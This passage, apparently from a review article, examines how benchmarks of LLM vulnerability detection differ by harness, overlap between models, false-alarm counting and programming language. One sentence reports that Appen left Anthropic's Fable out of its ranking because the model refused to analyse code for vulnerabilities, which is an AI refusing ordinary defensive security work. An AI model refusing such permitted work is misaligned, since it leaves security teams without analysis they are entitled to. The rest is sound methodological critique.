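The costs in the table are another reason to doubt that the engineered prompt by itself caused GLM-5.1's jump to 71.5 flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde also tried that prompt with six kinds of added context. With each kind, GLM-5.1 and Composer cost at most about a third as much as with the prompt alone. GLM-5.1 found between 31.5 and 42 flaws in these runs, close to its result with the minimal prompt. If the engineered prompt caused the jump, it is odd that so little of the gain remained when they added information to it.

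The extra context may have made these two models stop early. Or something else may have differed, because the runs with the engineered prompt alone came from the first experiment and all the others came from the second. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the effect of the prompt on GLM-5.1 may be smaller than it appears in the table. GPT-5.5 and Gemma show no such gap in cost.

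Two runs per condition are also too few to measure small effects. GPT-5.5 found ten fewer flaws with the call graph than with the minimal prompt in the first run and ten more in the second, so its average did not change. GLM-5.1 found 29 flaws with the call graph in one run and 55 in the other. Galea Curmi and Wilde ask readers to treat the numbers as approximate.

One version of the experiment shows why giving every model the same tools doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The models got a small part of the call graph and a tool for looking up the rest. GPT-5.5 used the tool in all 70 batches of files where it was available, but Gemma used it in only 6 of 64. GPT-5.5 still found fewer flaws this way (77.5) than when it received the whole graph from the same source at the start.

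### The same models in different harnesses

Galea Curmi and Wilde kept each model in one agent program throughout. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) moved models between programs in *SWE-Test*, a benchmark published in September by a different team from the one behind CyberGym-E2E. They call these programs scaffolds, but they are general harnesses for running an agent and contain no security analysis.

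In SWE-Test's main tasks, a model gets the source code of a real C or C++ program and must write an input that makes the program take a specified branch, a point where the program does different things depending on a condition. The model does not have to find flaws. Every task has a solution, because a fuzzer, a tool that tries huge numbers of random inputs, had already reached each branch once. A program can check the answers automatically. There are 60 tasks from 16 programs. In the version reported here, the model can also use a checker to see how close its latest attempt came.

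Working out which input reaches a piece of code is a large part of proving a memory-safety flaw. A model could be good at it without being able to recognise a flaw, so the scores are only indirect evidence about finding vulnerabilities. They are better evidence about harnesses, because the tasks, the models and the scoring stayed the same:

| Model | Claude Code | Model developer's own harness | Terminus 2 |
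|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | – | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% | – | 20.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | – | 1.7% |

All five models did much better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Terminus 2, a generic harness. Kimi and Qwen also scored about twice as high in Claude Code as in their own developers' harnesses. This counts against the common assumption that a model performs best in the software its developer built for it. Qwen3.7-Max passed 1.7% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex.

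The harness also changed the ranking. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 7 points in Claude Code but lost to it by almost 11 in Terminus 2. Extra tool calls do not explain the gaps. Kimi K2.6 made a median of about 240 tool calls per task in Terminus 2 and 68 in Kimi Code, yet passed far fewer tasks in Terminus 2.

Each configuration tried each task once, and the percentages exclude attempts that produced no score. Kimi's 3.7% in Terminus 2 seems to be a single success, which would mean fewer than half of its 60 attempts received a score. A gap like Qwen's, with 18 successes in one harness and none in another, is much too large to be due to chance.

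Shi and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. At its default setting, it passed 14 of the 60 tasks, the fewest of the seven models tested in Claude Code. It passed 15 at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Its 38.3% pass rate at high effort would have ranked third, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and two Kimi models, though those ran at their own default settings and might also have improved at high effort. Without a checker to consult, GLM-5.1 passed 4 tasks at low effort, 2 at medium and 11 at high. The small differences could be due to chance, but the gain from high effort appeared in both versions of the test.

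### Whether models find the same flaws

Echo, a company that sells security-hardened versions of open-source software, concluded in November that if different models find different flaws, a ranking matters less and a security team should use several models. It tested Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, using the same framework to find and check flaws. Echo's press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), reports that only one of 121 potential issues appeared in all three models' results. Twenty appeared in two models' results, and 100 (83%) appeared in just one.

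The 121 issues are candidates, and Echo has not confirmed them all. The models first produced 446 findings. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Echo then removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker could not reach. All three models had flagged eight of the original findings, but Echo removed seven of those, so agreement between models did not guarantee that a report was right.

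Echo tried to prove only the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical. Smith (2026) interviewed Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie and reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that 31 kept a high rating, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 did not work. GLM-5.3, one of the three models in the test, wrote the proofs, so a real flaw that it could not exploit might have counted as a failure, whichever model found it.

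The amount of overlap also depends on what counts as finding a flaw. All three models detected one issue, but GLM-5.3 rated it critical, Mythos rated it high, and Sol classified it as documented behaviour rather than a flaw. Echo's own check rated it low.

The largest gap in Echo's evidence is that each model scanned each project only once, as Smith reports. Chance alone could produce Echo's result. Suppose three identical scanners each had a one-in-six chance of finding any given flaw. Of the flaws that at least one scanner found, about 82% would be found by only one, 16% by two and 1% by all three, which is close to the 83%, 17% and 1% that Echo reported.

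But scanners that erratic would have a Jaccard index of about 0.09 between runs, and the lowest in Georgian's test was 0.35. At 0.35, at most about 74% of the flaws found in three runs of a single model would appear in only one run. At a more typical 0.5, the maximum would be 60%. Echo's figure was 83%, so the models probably do differ in what they find, unless they were much less consistent on Echo's projects than on Conduit. A second scan with each model would have helped to settle this, and would have cost about $355 at Echo's prices ($303 for Mythos, $30 for Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3).

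In one of Echo's examples, only Mythos found a flaw that lets a malformed file crash a service. Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and that Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack. Either model might have searched differently on a second attempt, so it is hard to tell whether they missed the flaw because of habit or luck.

Semgrep's audit of access-check flaws seems to contradict Echo because the two tests measured overlap between models differently. In Semgrep's audit, pooling the results of five models added only one flaw to the seven that the best model had found. Semgrep counted only matches with a short list of one type of flaw, and the models differed on just four of the 27 entries. Echo had no list and accepted any type of flaw, so each model had far more chances to report something the others didn't.

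A fixed list also hides any differences in the unlisted flaws that models find. *DeepsecBench*, from DeepSec's maker Vercel, compromises between the two approaches by measuring recall against 231 known findings and using another model to judge any others. Finding a real flaw outside the list improves a model's precision but not its recall.

Models also look more different than they are when each gets only one or two runs. Semgrep had each model scan the code five times, which gave each one several chances to find what another had found. GLM-5.3's two runs on Conduit found 160 flaws in total, 78 of which appeared in only one run. If the two runs had come from different models, a report could have said that 49% of the flaws were unique to one model.

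In the whole Georgian study, only 38 of the 265 flaws (14.3%) were each found by just one configuration. This doesn't mean that Georgian's models agreed more than Echo's did, because a flaw that one configuration found had 46 more chances to be found, in two runs of each of the other 23, while a flaw in Echo's test had two. In SWE-Test's open search for bugs, which was closer to Echo's design, five models worked on each of 11 programs for 12 hours. They found 13 confirmed bugs, of which at least eight were each found by only one model.

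Echo's advice to use several models suits its own product, Echo Frontier, which does this, but independent evidence supports part of the advice. Every configuration in Georgian's test missed more than a third of the known flaws. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* found that four models together reported many more flaws than any one of them, and that adding even a much smaller second model helped.

However, combining lists of flaws nearly always produces a longer list, even when they all come from the same model. A second run of GLM-5.3 added 33 flaws to the 127 from its first. For a security team that already uses GLM-5.3, a different model is the better choice for the second scan only if it would add more than 33 flaws at the same cost.

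## How false alarms are counted: RealVuln, Appen, AWS and SecLens

A second scan also adds false alarms, which someone has to check. Publishers count these differently, and the counting method alone can change which model ranks first.

### Three rates with similar names

In its 2025 test of coding agents, Semgrep gave Claude Code a "false positive rate" of 86% because 284 of its 330 reports were wrong. This figure is one minus precision. AWS's *The state of AI for security*, which introduces a test called Deception Benchmark, uses the same term for the share of safe code samples that a model flags. Galea Curmi and Wilde's false-report rate is also a share of reports, but it includes unconfirmed ones. They calculate it separately for security flaws and ordinary bugs.

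The same tool can have very different false-alarm rates under Semgrep's and AWS's methods. Claude Code raised 284 false alarms in more than 800,000 lines of code, so it must have flagged far less than 86% of the safe code.

To convert one rate into the other, a reader also needs the base rate, which is the share of the code that is vulnerable:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + f × (1 − b))

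Here b is the base rate and f is the share of safe code that the tool flags. Take a detector that catches 80% of flaws and flags 5% of safe functions:

| | Balanced test set | Ordinary code base |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 500 | 50 |
| Safe functions | 500 | 9,950 |
| Flaws caught | 400 | 40 |
| False alarms | 25 | about 498 |
| Precision | 94% | about 7% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the ordinary code base, safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate on safe code produces many more false alarms than correct reports.

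AWS considers a model ready for production only if it flags less than 10% of safe code and misses less than 10% of flaws. A model at that limit would catch 45 of the 50 flaws in the ordinary code base and raise 995 false alarms, a precision of about 4%. Precision would probably be higher in practice, because most ordinary code is easier to judge than AWS's samples, but a model could meet the limit even if most of its reports were false alarms.

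### AWS's deceptive samples

AWS built its benchmark from code that looks dangerous, whether or not it is. In one example, a web application puts a visitor's input into a database query, but the query treats the input only as data, so an attacker gains nothing. For 2,707 of the 9,695 scored samples, the answer depends on where the code runs, since a network rule, for example, may block the attack. Twelve models had to label each sample vulnerable or safe in a single reply, without tools. AWS tried a direct prompt and one it calls "proof-of-exploit".

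The table shows 6 of the 24 results. About half of the samples are vulnerable, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Safe code flagged | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, proof-of-exploit | 79.3% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4, proof-of-exploit | 77.7% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 77.3% | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 60.2% | 81.0% | 1.5% |
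| GPT-5.6 Sol, proof-of-exploit | 58.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Mistral Large, direct | 52.2% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 5 had the highest accuracy, and GPT-5.4 had the fewest false alarms. Mistral Large tied for the fewest missed flaws because it flagged almost everything as vulnerable. A ranking by recall alone would put it in a tie for first, although it had the lowest accuracy of all 24 models.

All of these error rates are probably much higher than they would be on ordinary code, because AWS tested its samples on leading models and kept only those that the models did not easily get right. AWS does not name these models. If they include some of the 12, the benchmark is harder for those models than for the others, which could affect the ranking.

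Several reviewers independently check each label in the AWS test. If they disagree, AWS takes the unusual step of moving the sample to an unscored pool instead of correcting the label. This keeps most wrong labels out of the results. A human check of 100 scored samples found no errors, so the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. But the scored set also leaves out code that experts disagree about, which users of a real scanner have to deal with.

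AWS's own model, Nova 2 Lite, ranked ninth of the 12 models by its better accuracy score, whereas some other publishers' products finished first in their own comparisons.

### RealVuln and the F3 score

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) ranked 15 scanners on 26 small Python applications written with deliberate flaws. The ground truth has 676 flaws and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look vulnerable. Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, whose scanner finished first. They disclose this conflict of interest and have published their data and scoring code.

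Their main measure is F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. With P for precision and R for recall:

F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)

Suppose scanner A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, while scanner B has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.6. A scores higher on F1, by 0.45 to 0.40, but B scores higher on F3, by 0.55 to 0.32.

The same reversal happened in RealVuln. The table shows F1 and F3 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for seven of the 15 scanners.

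| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 45.6% | 57.8 | 47.7 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 92.7% | 26.3% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Semgrep, free edition | 20.5% | 17.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk | 28.2% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| GitHub SecLab Taskflow Agent | 60.5% | 7.7% | 13.7 | 8.4 |

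Kolega.Dev leads on F3 but comes sixth on F1, behind five general-purpose models. Semgrep and Snyk also change places.

Pellew and Raza's results only partly support their claim that three tiers hold under all their metrics, with specialised security scanners first, general-purpose models second and rule-based tools last. Every general-purpose model beats every rule-based tool on F1, F2 and F3. But Kolega.Dev, a specialised scanner, ranks in the middle of the general-purpose models on F1. The only other specialised scanner, GitHub's, ranks below all of those models on every metric and beats just one rule-based tool, SonarQube.

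Kolega.Dev overtakes Sonnet 4.6 once recall counts about 1.7 times as much as precision, so it would have won with a much less extreme weight than nine. It also leads on F2, which gives recall four times the weight of precision. A later edition of the benchmark, described by Hasan, ranks scanners by recall alone. The announcement of that edition includes praise for Grok 4.20's precision of 93% but no precision figure for the winner, Kolega Enterprise.

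### Appen's ranking by recall

Appen, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, also put recall first. *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026) describes the company's test of 21 models on 141 flaws in 41 small web applications. Two experts independently listed the flaws in each application, and a third decided the final list.

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on recall, at 62.4%, but eighth on F1. None of the top five models by recall were among the top five by F1, which included Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mistral Medium 3.5 filed 586 reports to reach a recall of 57.5% and came last on F1.

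Sinanan-Singh publishes both rankings and explains why she prefers recall. A buyer with few people to review reports could use the same data to choose a different model.

### Five job roles in SecLens

*SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) scored the same results separately for five roles. It tested 12 models on 203 functions, each with a known flaw, and on the repaired versions of those functions, and took 35 measurements of each model's work. Each role's score combines 12 to 16 of these measurements, with its own weights. The chief information security officer's score emphasises serious flaws that a model misses, while the head of engineering's emphasises precision, speed and cost.

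| Model | Overall benchmark score | Security officer | Head of engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.6% | 73.3 | 66.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.8% | 71.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 48.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 37.3% | 45.2 | 76.3 |

Qwen3-Coder gets a D for the security officer role and an A for the head of engineering role, a gap of 31 points. Halder and colleagues conclude that cautious models suit engineering teams, which want few false alarms.

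The A is less impressive than it sounds because Qwen3-Coder rarely called anything vulnerable, so it raised few false alarms but missed almost every flaw. GPT-5.4 was similar. Its results on injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's input as a command, are consistent with finding 3 of 31 and raising one false alarm.

This result comes from how the measures are weighted. Halder and colleagues had no cost data for Qwen3-Coder, and two measures of how well a model locates a flaw do not apply when the model sees only one function. The remaining measures in Qwen3-Coder's engineering score carry 55 points of weight. Speed, token use, correct formatting and freedom from crashes account for 31 of those points, precision for 12 and recall for 5. Much of the gap between the two roles is therefore unrelated to false alarms.

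Role-specific scores are still a good idea, because they show the publisher's priorities. MatterSec Labs' *The best model depends on who is asking* lets readers pick a role and see how the ranking changes. Halder and colleagues store the weights in files that users can edit. An engineering score that required a minimum recall would be more useful than the published one.

### Paired scoring

Another approach is to score each flaw together with its repair. The model gets credit only if it reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and does not report it in the repaired one. AISLE's check of the repaired FreeBSD function did this for a single flaw. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVul*, do it for 1,000 past flaws, mostly in C and C++ programs:

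paired accuracy = pairs with both versions judged correctly / all pairs

A program that reports the flaw in both versions every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Its F1 is 0.67, but its paired accuracy is 0.

Paired scoring requires a way to decide whether a report describes the right flaw. Sun and colleagues give the example of a C function that downloads message headers and may try to use memory that an earlier step failed to allocate. The function also has a second flaw of the same type, involving a different variable. A scoring rule that compares only location and type could credit a model with finding the first flaw when it had found only the second.

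ChainVul therefore records the lines of code and conditions essential to each flaw, and GPT-5.5 judges whether a report covers them. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched those of human experts for 66% to 78% of reports, depending on which model wrote them. A simpler rule that counted every report as a detection matched the experts for 35% to 58%. GPT-5.5 was also one of the four models tested, and its verdicts matched the experts' most often on its own reports. Replacing the automatic verdicts with human ones on 100 samples did not change the models' ranking.

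Paired accuracy also ignores reports about anything except the target flaw. A model could file 20 wrong reports about other parts of both versions and still get a perfect score.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) shows how many findings can go uncounted when false alarms are counted only for the target flaw. Anthropic's Defending Code harness, running Claude Opus 5.5, found the target flaw in 81.5% of 260 buggy programs, compared with 73.8% for the same model in a simpler review. The harness never reported the target flaw in the companion version of each program, which served as a control. But it filed an average of 6.2 other findings per companion, and the researchers warn that these results do not establish its precision. If only the first finding in each report can count, both methods find the target flaw in at most 54.6% of programs, and the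 harness's advantage disappears.

### Unlisted flaws, duplicates and severity

RealVuln and Appen both count a report as a false alarm if it matches nothing on their lists, even though it may describe a real flaw that the experts missed. Sinanan-Singh acknowledges this and says Appen is now testing the unmatched reports on the applications. Counting real flaws as false alarms lowers the scores of the models that report the most. Kolega.Dev's published rates imply about 860 false alarms. If a quarter of these were real flaws, its precision would be 54% instead of 39%.

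Reviewing reports by hand can cause the opposite error, counting false alarms as real vulnerabilities. In Semgrep's 2025 test, many of Claude Code's reports of missing access checks looked correct until researchers tried them on the running application. Those trials lowered Claude Code's measured precision considerably. A vendor that only reads the reports might publish a higher precision for the same output.

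Some reports are useful without describing a vulnerability. Claude Code often suggested a safer way to write a database query that was already safe. Semgrep counted these suggestions as false alarms, though less serious ones than others. Galea Curmi and Wilde avoid a similar problem by putting ordinary bugs in a separate category.

Duplicate reports of the same flaw can also change a score. RealVuln matches each listed flaw to only one report, so a second report normally counts as a false alarm. Appen seems to be more lenient. Mistral Medium 3.5 filed 586 reports and found about 81 flaws, which leaves about 505 reports, but Appen puts its false alarms at no more than 474. The remaining 31 or so may be duplicates. Semgrep warns that duplicates can also arise between scans, because when a tool misses a flaw in one scan and finds it again in the next, the tracking software may treat it as new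 and open a second ticket.

Most of these scores give a model full credit for finding a real but trivial flaw even if it calls the flaw critical, which can lead engineers to fix the wrong problem first. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports exaggerated severity separately from false alarms. During the product's trial, the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90% and the false-positive rate by more than 50%. The announcement gives no starting rates, so these figures do not show how many errors remain.

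### Refusals and failed scans

A model that returns nothing raises no false alarms, and testers disagree about whether to count the missing output as a failure. Appen left Anthropic's Fable out of its ranking because the model refused to analyse code for vulnerabilities. If a scanner produces no output for an application, Pellew and Raza count every flaw in that application as missed.

Pellew and Raza's rule affected Claude Opus 4.6, which completed only 19 of the 26 applications. If the flaws were spread evenly across the applications and each model were scored only on those it finished, Opus 4.6 would have an F3 of about 64 and Sonnet 4.6 about 58. In the published results, Sonnet 4.6 ranks above Opus 4.6.

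Sometimes a model doesn't report a flaw because of the harness it runs in. Snyk's VulnBench 2.0, described in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), includes 20 flaws of types that Claude Code's built-in security review excludes or restricts. One type is the open redirect, in which a trusted site forwards visitors to an address that an attacker chose. A model found 9 of the 20 flaws with the review's built-in policy and 16 without it. On 78 other flaws, its results barely changed (69 with the policy and 71 without). Snyk counts the drop from 16 to 9 as missed flaws because attackers could reach all of them, but a team that had chosen to ignore open redirects might count it as a reduction in noise.

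Counting a refusal as a miss makes sense in a buyer's guide, because a customer gets nothing from a model that refuses. The same scoring would mislead a government that wants to know what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

### How much more a missed flaw should count

Pellew and Raza argue for favouring recall because an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Sinanan-Singh says a missed flaw can lead to a breach that the company has to explain to its board, while a false alarm takes up about an hour of a developer's time.

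RealVuln's results support this argument for code with many flaws. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, Kolega.Dev found about 210 more flaws and raised about 770 more false alarms, just under four for each extra flaw. If each false alarm takes an hour to check, that is less than four hours of work per extra flaw, which most companies would accept for a serious one.

But RealVuln's applications contain about one listed flaw for every 30 lines of code. If flaws were 100 times rarer and the scanners raised as many false alarms per line, each extra flaw found would take one person about 370 hours, or nine weeks. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because deliberately vulnerable code contains more suspicious patterns than ordinary code, and some of the "false" reports may be real flaws. Still, the argument for favouring recall depends heavily on how common flaws are, and F3 gives recall the same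 weight regardless.

Weighting recall heavily also works badly on balanced test sets. If half of the samples are vulnerable, a program that flags every sample gets an F3 of 0.91. On AWS's results, Mistral Large with the direct prompt would score about the same, while GPT-5.4, which had the fewest false alarms, would score about 0.68.

Pellew and Raza cite industry experience that developers stop trusting a tool when its false-positive rate exceeds roughly 30%, but call this "a usability concern, not a security one". They do not say whether the rate is the share of reports that are wrong or the share of safe code that is flagged. Their distinction is hard to defend, because a correct report protects nobody if developers have stopped reading the tool's output. If the 30% refers to reports, Kolega.Dev's tool had twice that rate.

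F1 does not solve the problem either. *Proof Not Promises*, by engineers at the payments company Block, warns that a respectable F1 score can hide too many false alarms or a failure to find the most important flaw.

The best reason to favour recall is that a machine can sometimes check the findings. When a proof can show that a memory-safety flaw is real, a model can report hundreds of suspected flaws and people need to read only the confirmed ones. Missing access checks are harder to confirm automatically, because someone has to know who should be allowed to see what. AWS adds that no such test can prove code safe, and doubts that asking the same model again adds new knowledge. That doubt may be too strong, since AISLE's review rounds appear to have removed false alarms.

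## How results change with the programming language

Memory-safety flaws occur mainly in C and C++, while missing access checks are typical of web applications in languages such as Python and TypeScript. Many tests use only one or two languages, so a model's rank may depend partly on the language of the test code. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same procedure to C, C++, JavaScript and Python.

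### One to nine flaws per file

Pushkar and colleagues took 1,000 files in each language from GitHub, all between 7,500 and 10,000 tokens long. The model Qwen2.5-32B picked flaws from a public list of 25 dangerous types to suit each file, then rewrote the file to include one, three, five or nine of them. Five models had to name the types of flaw in each file, but not their locations.

The table shows recall for four of the models, first with one flaw per file and then with nine.

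| Model | C | C++ | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% → 46% | 82% → 45% | 93% → 43% | 51% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91% → 39% | 81% → 32% | 92% → 31% | 49% → 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% → 30% | 80% → 24% | 95% → 27% | 55% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% → 15% | 64% → 18% | 78% → 23% | 47% → 45% |

In C, C++ and JavaScript, the models found a much smaller share of the flaws as the number of flaws per file grew. Llama named exactly the right set of flaws in 94% of the C files with one flaw, but in only 5% of those with nine. Python was the hardest language when files had one flaw and the easiest when they had nine, so these results don't support a fixed ranking of languages by difficulty.

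The models' ranking changed less between languages than their scores did. With nine flaws per file, Llama came first and Qwen2.5 32B last in every language, and the middle two swapped places only in Python, where they were one point apart. With one flaw per file, GPT-4o mini was third of the four in C and C++ but first in JavaScript and Python, by only two and four points.

The low Python scores may reflect bad labels. Pushkar and colleagues assumed that Qwen2.5-32B had inserted every flaw they asked it to. If some Python insertions failed, every model would have missed those flaws. That would explain why four models of very different ability all scored between 47% and 55% on Python files with one flaw. Failed insertions could also explain part of the decline in the other languages, because inserting nine flaws in one rewrite is harder than inserting one.

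Other figures may also be unreliable. The fifth model, Mistral Small 3.2, has published results for Python and C that are identical to the last decimal, which is almost certainly a copying error. Nearly all the precision figures are above 99%, although the models were reading real code that probably had flaws of its own, and models raise many false alarms in most other tests.

*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, compared six models and found that F1 scores were highest on Java, then C++, then C. Pushkar and colleagues, by contrast, found that models did better on C than on C++ when files had one flaw.

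### The same two agents on C/C++ and Java

Results can also differ between languages because the tests contain different types of flaw. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on whole projects containing 265 known flaws. The two agents were almost tied in C and C++, where Codex found 66 of 110 flaws and Claude Code found 65. Claude Code was well ahead in Java, finding 127 of 155 flaws to Codex's 99.

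| Type of flaw | Known flaws | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++: memory never released | 50 | 34 | 40 |
| C/C++: memory used after release | 25 | 10 | 9 |
| C/C++: use of an empty pointer | 35 | 22 | 16 |
| Java: file or other resource never closed | 50 | 39 | 45 |
| Java: path traversal | 49 | 37 | 44 |
| Java: cross-site scripting | 28 | 14 | 18 |
| Java: code injection | 17 | 7 | 15 |
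| Java: command injection | 11 | 2 | 5 |

The flaw type most alike in the two languages is the failure to release something the program no longer needs, which is memory in the C/C++ cases and usually an open file or connection in the Java ones. In each language, Claude Code found six more of the 50 flaws of this type than Codex did. Codex matched Claude Code overall in C and C++ mainly because of null-pointer flaws, which the Java set did not include. A C/C++ test of only memory leaks would have put Claude Code 12 percentage points ahead, and one of only null-pointer flaws would have put Codex 17 points ahead.

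Li and colleagues also attributed some of the difficulty in C to the functions that large projects often define for reserving and releasing memory, which the agents did not always recognise. In one case, both agents missed a leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines because they never identified the project's own function for reserving memory. When the researchers gave the agents the names of these functions, Codex's score on leaks rose from 34 to 45 of 50 and Claude Code's from 40 to 48. In both languages, missed flaws tended to be in longer files.

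To study false alarms, the researchers ran the tools on current versions of 24 open-source projects and modules. Their false discovery rate is the share of sampled reports that were wrong:

| Tool | C/C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 9% (2 of 22) | 32% (7 of 22) |
| Claude Code | 74% (40 of 54) | 82% (63 of 77) |
| CodeQL | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 93% |

Codex's rate was more than three times as high in Java as in C and C++, but the difference is only five reports and could easily be due to chance. The two agents differ from each other much more than either differs between languages. However, Li and colleagues used Codex to decide which reports were right, including its own. People checked 621 of these decisions and agreed with 94%, which makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one in Codex's favour.

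### Why F1 can hide a change in false alarms

F1 is a poor measure for comparing languages, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*. They gave two small models extra training on C and C++ examples, then had them label Java samples as vulnerable or safe. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, flagged 76% of the safe samples as vulnerable before this training, 87% after light training, and all of them after extensive training. Its F1 barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.68.

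The Java set contains 1,415 vulnerable and 1,325 safe samples. The table compares the extensively trained version with the version that raised the fewest false alarms. The second version was lightly trained and received each sample as a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code's grammar, instead of ordinary text.

| | Light training, syntax tree | Extensive training, text |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable samples flagged | 1,023 | 1,415 |
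| Vulnerable samples missed | 392 | 0 |
| Safe samples flagged | 773 | 1,325 |
| False-positive rate | 58% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Another way to write F1 makes the reason clear:

F1 = 2 × flaws caught / (2 × flaws caught + false alarms + flaws missed)

The first version scores 2,046/3,211, or 0.64, and the second scores 2,830/4,155, or 0.68. The formula does not count safe samples that a model correctly does not flag. The second version had none of these, but it scored higher because it caught 392 more flaws.

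F1 also depends on the share of samples that are vulnerable, which can distort comparisons between languages. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on Python too. Before any extra training, the model caught a larger share of the flaws in Python than in Java (89% compared with 83%) and wrongly flagged a smaller share of the safe samples (70% compared with 76%). Yet its F1 was lower on Python (0.59 compared with 0.65) because only 38% of the Python samples were vulnerable, compared with 52% of the Java samples.

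The false-positive rate depended much more on the training and the input format than on the programming language. Under the same conditions, the rates for Java and Python never differed by more than six percentage points. The type of flaw also mattered far more than the language. Before extra training, Qwen3-8B flagged none of the safe Java samples in the insecure-cookie category but all of those in the command-injection category.

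Chen and colleagues think the models learned to treat function names and phrasing common in vulnerable C code as signs of danger, then flagged safe code in other languages that had similar features. In Python, light training raised the false-positive rate for weak random numbers from 5% to 56%. This is a good reason to test a specialised detector in every language it will be used on. The finding is weaker evidence about the leading general-purpose models, which are far larger than the two models in the study and did not get this narrow training.

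### Labels, questions and age

The datasets for different languages often come from different teams with different ways of deciding what counts as a flaw. Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis (2026), in *Large language models for vulnerability detection*, used four datasets to compare models on code for Android phones, connected devices and blockchains:

| Dataset | Code | Source of the labels |
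|---|---|---|
| LVDAndro | Real Android apps | Automatic scanners |
| Vulcorpus | 100 Android samples in Java | The researchers, who wrote the samples |
| IR-Fuzz | Ethereum smart contracts | Manual checks by the dataset's makers |
| IoTvulCode | C/C++ code for connected devices | Three automatic scanners |

Where scanners supplied the labels, a model scores well by agreeing with the scanners, even when they are wrong. The labels alone could therefore make a model do worse on the connected-device code than on the smart contracts, even if it understood both languages equally well. The two Android datasets also use lists of common mobile risks from different years, 2016 for the LVDAndro samples in the test and 2024 for Vulcorpus.

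Kouliaridis and colleagues conclude that none of their 11 models was consistently best across all the datasets, but they ran only two, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, on all four. They ran the other nine, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only on the 100 samples in Vulcorpus, because running them on the larger datasets would have taken too much time and money. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a ranking of 11 models changes from one kind of code to another. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) repeats the conclusion in a way that suggests all 11 were tested on all four datasets.

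Even within one language, the test setup can change the scores substantially. For *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026), the security company ZeroPath gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 435 vulnerable C functions from PrimeVul, one at a time, along with the repaired version of each, and asked it to describe any flaws it saw. Depending on the prompt, it identified the known flaw in 25% to 29% of the vulnerable functions and reported at least one flaw in 37% to 52% of the repaired ones. Some of those may have been real flaws that the repair did not address. With the prompt that produced the most detections, Opus identified 160 of the known flaws in at least one of three runs, but only 83 in all three.

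Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, also gave models single functions, most of them in C. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, called 440 of 451 functions vulnerable, or 98%. But all 451 were vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

The yes-or-no question doesn't explain the whole difference, because Lira and colleagues also checked a sample of the explanations by hand and judged 93.6% of Haiku's correct. The remaining gap may come from the choice of functions or from more generous grading. The two tests, both mostly of C functions, differ by about 70 points, which is more than any gap between languages in the studies above. Walker warns against applying ZeroPath's results to other languages, and they may not apply to other tests in C either.

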